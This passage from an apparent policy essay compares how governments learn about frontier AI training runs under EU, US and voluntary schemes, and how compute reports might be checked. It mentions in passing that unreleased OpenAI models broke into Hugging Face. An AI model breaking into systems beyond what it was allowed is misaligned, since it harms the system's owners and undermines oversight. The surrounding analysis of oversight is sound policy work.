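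Virkkunen did not mention training compute or scaling results. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month. The first known use of the new powers followed an accident. It is reasonable to start with security logs when investigating a break-in, but the Office could have asked for the compute file at any time since August, and there is no public evidence that it has.

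The companies may also have a legal defence. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, and OpenAI had not released the models that broke into Hugging Face. A recital also exempts models used only for a company's internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or affect people's rights.

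This is hard to reconcile with the early notice. The most likely reading is that a company must report a run in progress if it plans to sell the resulting model, but need not report a model it will keep for its own staff. A model that writes much of the code for the next product might still count as essential to that product, and a court could rule either way. Until one does, the Commission's access is weakest for the internal models whose loss and scores OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish in late 2026.

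### The American order of 2023

President Biden's October 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their training plans, how they secured the training process, who held the model's parameters, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and capacity.

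In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Each quarter, a company would say whether, in the next six months, it planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations or expected to acquire a computing cluster covered by the rule. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. They never issued a final version, and President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts.

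In January 2024 the White House said it had compelled leading developers to report vital information, especially safety test results. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey later that year but did not publish the answers or the names of the companies that responded.

The order was probably revoked before any model above its reporting threshold was released. Grok 3, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data, came out about four weeks after the revocation. At least part of its training must have taken place while the order was in force. This makes it the clearest case of a training run that officials should have heard about in advance, though outsiders do not know whether they did.

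The Trump administration has shown some interest in a federal reporting standard, partly to override state laws. It told the Federal Communications Commission to consider one that would displace conflicting state rules, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

### Access for government testers

Voluntary testing has replaced the American reporting requirement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published summaries of their findings.

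Testers can learn things from a model that they couldn't learn from compute figures, such as whether it can help an amateur make a pathogen. But the agreements give them a model to test, usually a nearly finished one, and no right to the records of how the company made it. A company can also leave the arrangement. An official who relied on the institutes alone would learn that a model was dangerous shortly before its release. Under the 2023 order, the same official would have learned six months earlier that someone was planning to train it.

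In June 2026 Trump signed an order that added a second voluntary channel. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, security agencies will develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the score at which a model is "covered". Developers may then give the agencies up to 30 days' access to a covered model, on terms that protect the developers' secrets, before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any power to license models.

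A test of ability avoids the weakness of a compute threshold, which can miss capable models trained with little compute. But because the benchmark and pass mark are secret, the public can't tell which models are covered, and outside researchers can't judge whether the pass mark is sensible. CAISI has no role in the order, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, even though testing models is its job.

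### The White House accord and Amodei's outline

When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Sam Altman connected them to a White House accord under which, he wrote in a post reproduced by Mowshowitz, labs had agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Altman described the accord correctly, but its terms are limited. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. None of these layers involves a report to the government or the public. The companies also promised to meet regularly about standards.

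The six signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, later agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards a month later. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is harsh on the auditors, who could turn out to be good, but a company would have to report an audit it disliked only to its own directors.

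Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the accord with advocating steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but asks for a law that goes much further. The law would require a company to assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. According to provisions quoted by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, evaluators inside each lab would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls, and the most sensitive information would go to "independent evaluators and/or regulators".

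The "and/or" matters a great deal because it leaves open who receives the information. If regulators receive it, they can compare companies and notice when the whole industry speeds up. If only evaluators do, the government may hear nothing until an evaluator raises an alarm. Anthropic's draft bill of October is closer to the second arrangement, because evaluators would report to the Commerce Department when they find a catastrophic danger. TechSpot adds that the lab could pay its own evaluators, provided this did not compromise their independence, and that no other federal agency could suspend a model.

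*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei also calls for federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. New York could then still demand compute figures from companies. The kind of federal standard that the Federal Communications Commission is considering might forbid such demands.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper by the legal scholar Noam Kolt and nine co-authors, proposes that developers send safety-critical information to government, other developers and independent experts, and adjust the content for each recipient. A competitor could learn of a newly discovered danger without learning whose model showed it or how the company trained that model. Most enacted schemes provide information only to officials, who get a lot, and to the public, which gets very little.

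### Checking a report against the chips

Officials who receive a compute figure can check it with the same arithmetic that outsiders use. For example, if a model uses 400 billion parameters for each token, the formula C ≈ 6ND implies that a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used about 33 trillion training tokens. At 40% utilisation, the run would occupy about 26,000 H100 chips for 90 days and consume nearly 80 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The European file must include parameters, data, time and energy as well as compute. A company that reported half its actual compute would therefore have to falsify several other figures to keep the file consistent, and its energy use is also recorded on its electricity bill.

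The check is too coarse to settle a close case. Utilisation varies enough between large runs that a company could use 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, report 9 × 10²⁵, and still give plausible figures for everything else.

Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a stricter method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It has three parts:

1. Each AI chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory.
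2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the data, settings and saved copies of the model that produced the final result.
3. Inspectors track who owns the chips, so that nobody can assemble a large unrecorded cluster.

An inspector picks chips at random and asks the developer to show which training run produced the fingerprints on them. The inspector then repeats short stretches of the training and checks that the resulting parameters match those in the transcript. If the developer had invented a smaller run, the repeated stretches would not reproduce the fingerprints.

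Sampling makes this cheaper than it sounds. If a run uses a fraction f of a company's chips and the inspector examines s of them, the chance of finding at least one chip from the run is

1 − (1 − f)^s

For 26,000 chips out of 700,000, f is about 0.037, and a random sample of 80 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 26,000. Repeating a thousandth of the training would take 8 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $110,000 at the chip price assumed earlier. The inspector could afford to do this for every large run in the world.

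Shavit's proposal for inspecting training runs relies on assumptions that are hard to meet. Chips now on the market do not record fingerprints of a model's parameters, and a developer could keep using them even if newer chips did. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute is used to generate attempts while the parameters stay the same, so fingerprints alone would miss it. The inspector also needs the training data and code to repeat a stretch of training, and companies guard those more closely than compute figures. Shavit suggested carrying out the inspection in a facility that both sides trust, which would release only the verdict.

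Cryptography might eventually remove the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such proofs for training, but their system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. The model in the example is 40,000 times larger, and its training would take many thousands of steps.

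In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed combining security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and human sources such as whistleblowers, so that anyone who cheated would have to defeat several independent checks. They warned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

| Scheme | Who receives what | When | How it is checked | What reaches the public |
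|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission: notice, and technical file on request | Notice within two weeks of the company knowing | Formal requests, evaluations, fines | Summary of training data |
| US order of 2023 | Commerce Department: plans, security, test results | Quarterly, under the proposed rule | Follow-up questions | Nothing |
| Testing agreements | US and UK institutes: access to models | Usually shortly before release | Testers use the model | Selected results |
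| US order of June 2026 | Security agencies: access to models | Up to 30 days before wider access | Classified tests | Nothing required |
| White House accord | Company's board: audit reports | No deadline for the audit | Auditor hired by the company | Nothing required |
| Kolt and colleagues | Officials, developers, experts: separate versions | During development and use | Review by outside experts | Parts suitable for civil society |
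| Amodei's outline | Evaluators, perhaps regulators: risk assessments | Start of training and of internal use | Embedded evaluators, mandatory tests | Less sensitive material |
| Shavit's scheme | Inspectors: chip records and transcripts | During or after the run | Repeating parts of the training | At most, the verdict |

### An unreleased run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A training run of this size is eight times the European threshold and four-fifths of the old American one. Anthropic says such a run can produce a frontier model. What officials would learn depends heavily on whether the company plans to sell the model.

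| Scheme | Company plans to release the model | Company keeps it for its own staff |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice of the run, then the file on request | Probably nothing |
| US order of 2023 | Nothing about the run | Nothing about the run |
| California and New York laws | Nothing | Nothing |
| Testing agreements | Access to the finished model, without its compute | Nothing, unless the company offers |
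| US order of June 2026 | Access, if the model passes the secret mark and the company agrees | Little, unless the company volunteers |
| White House accord | Nothing | Nothing |
| Amodei's outline | Risk assessment, if it goes to regulators | The same, with another at first internal use |
| Shavit's scheme | Confirmation of the run's size | Confirmation of the run's size |

The cluster rule in the 2023 order would not have filled the gap. The 26,000 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations per second, roughly a quarter of the reporting threshold of 10²⁰. A company that trained on part of a cluster above the threshold would have reported the cluster, but officials still would not have known whether it had carried out such a run. A cluster at the threshold can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, enough for nearly four such runs.

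While the run was under way, the public would learn nothing about it from any of these schemes. If the company then released the model in Europe, its data summary would show that the model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. That range includes the true figure of 33 trillion, and also a figure ten times as high.

### Theft, influence and expertise

Companies have reason to doubt that a government can keep their secrets. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of the US commerce secretary. A few months later, Biden's order directed companies to send their reports to her department. An office that holds files on every leading lab is also a more attractive target than any single lab.

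The danger of theft depends on what the office stores. The European file includes a description of how the company filtered its data, which would be worth far more to a thief than a compute figure. Officials could reduce the risk by storing only the numbers and reading the descriptions of methods at the company's offices. Article 78, which limits them to what is "strictly necessary", supports this approach.

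Industry influence is harder to guard against. An unsigned draft of the June order gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the signed version gave it 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the change "the AI industry's latest victory". Experts also move between government and industry. According to Ziosi and colleagues' biographical notes, one contributor to the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives incident reports. Such moves bring governments expertise they badly need, so banning them could do more harm than good. A better defence is to write rules that leave officials little room for favours. A duty to file a number by a fixed date is harder to quietly weaken than a duty to show that a model is acceptably safe.

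Governments can also gain influence over labs. Tom's Hardware expected criticism of the June order because it involves the government in labs' decisions about who gets early access to their strongest models. An administration could use that position to reward its friends. Collecting compute and loss figures gives officials much less to bargain with than receiving the models.

It is fair to ask whether officials could understand what they received, since the US order bypassed the government's own testing centre. Axios quotes an expert, Horowitz, who argues that labs have "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", so the government needs people who can evaluate the models. But the schemes demand different levels of skill. A few competent engineers could check compute, data and energy figures against one another. To judge why a company's loss had started to fall seven times faster,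 officials would need specialists who are scarce even inside the labs, and METR's experts disagreed about a similar question after 11 weeks with Anthropic's data. Kolt's independent experts or Amodei's embedded evaluators could help with that judgement, but officials could start checking the figures without them.

### Publishing totals, or publishing late

When reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether officials read them. Nobody outside government can say what the 2023 order achieved, because the answers were never made public in any form. Forecasters benefit from confidential reporting only if the government releases part of what it collects.

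Publishing only totals is the usual way to keep each company's figures confidential, but it works poorly with so few companies. Suppose three labs report their largest runs as 8 × 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the government publishes the sum, 8.8 × 10²⁶. The largest lab can subtract its own figure and learn that its rivals' runs used 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP combined. If it has a good estimate for one rival, it can estimate the other.

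The government would reveal less by publishing only counts of training runs by size. It could announce, for example, that of three reported runs, one used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and two used more. Forecasters could compare such counts with Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, which they can now check only against other estimates. If the counts included internal models, they would also show how many large runs never led to a product.

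The AI Act already requires something similar, because the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. However, the Commission can list a model for reasons other than compute, so a listing would not prove that the model had crossed 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Office has also begun to share general findings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum in November.

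Delayed release would give forecasters the actual figures, and year-old details would be of little use to competitors. Under a one-year rule, GPT-4's compute and loss would have become public in March 2024 and GPT-4.5's in February 2026, nine months before OpenAI published the loss values. Outsiders could have worked out when OpenAI's pretraining stalled, and they would have had the compute figures OpenAI still withholds.

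The same rule would have hidden the recovery for a year. OpenAI's loss began its steep fall in February 2026, so the first figures to show it would come out in February 2027. To give earlier warning, a government could ask each lab every quarter what percentage its loss had fallen on its own test text, and publish the median. The labs would not need a common test set. If only two labs reported, each could work out the other's figure from the median, but with five or more, the median would reveal little about any one lab.
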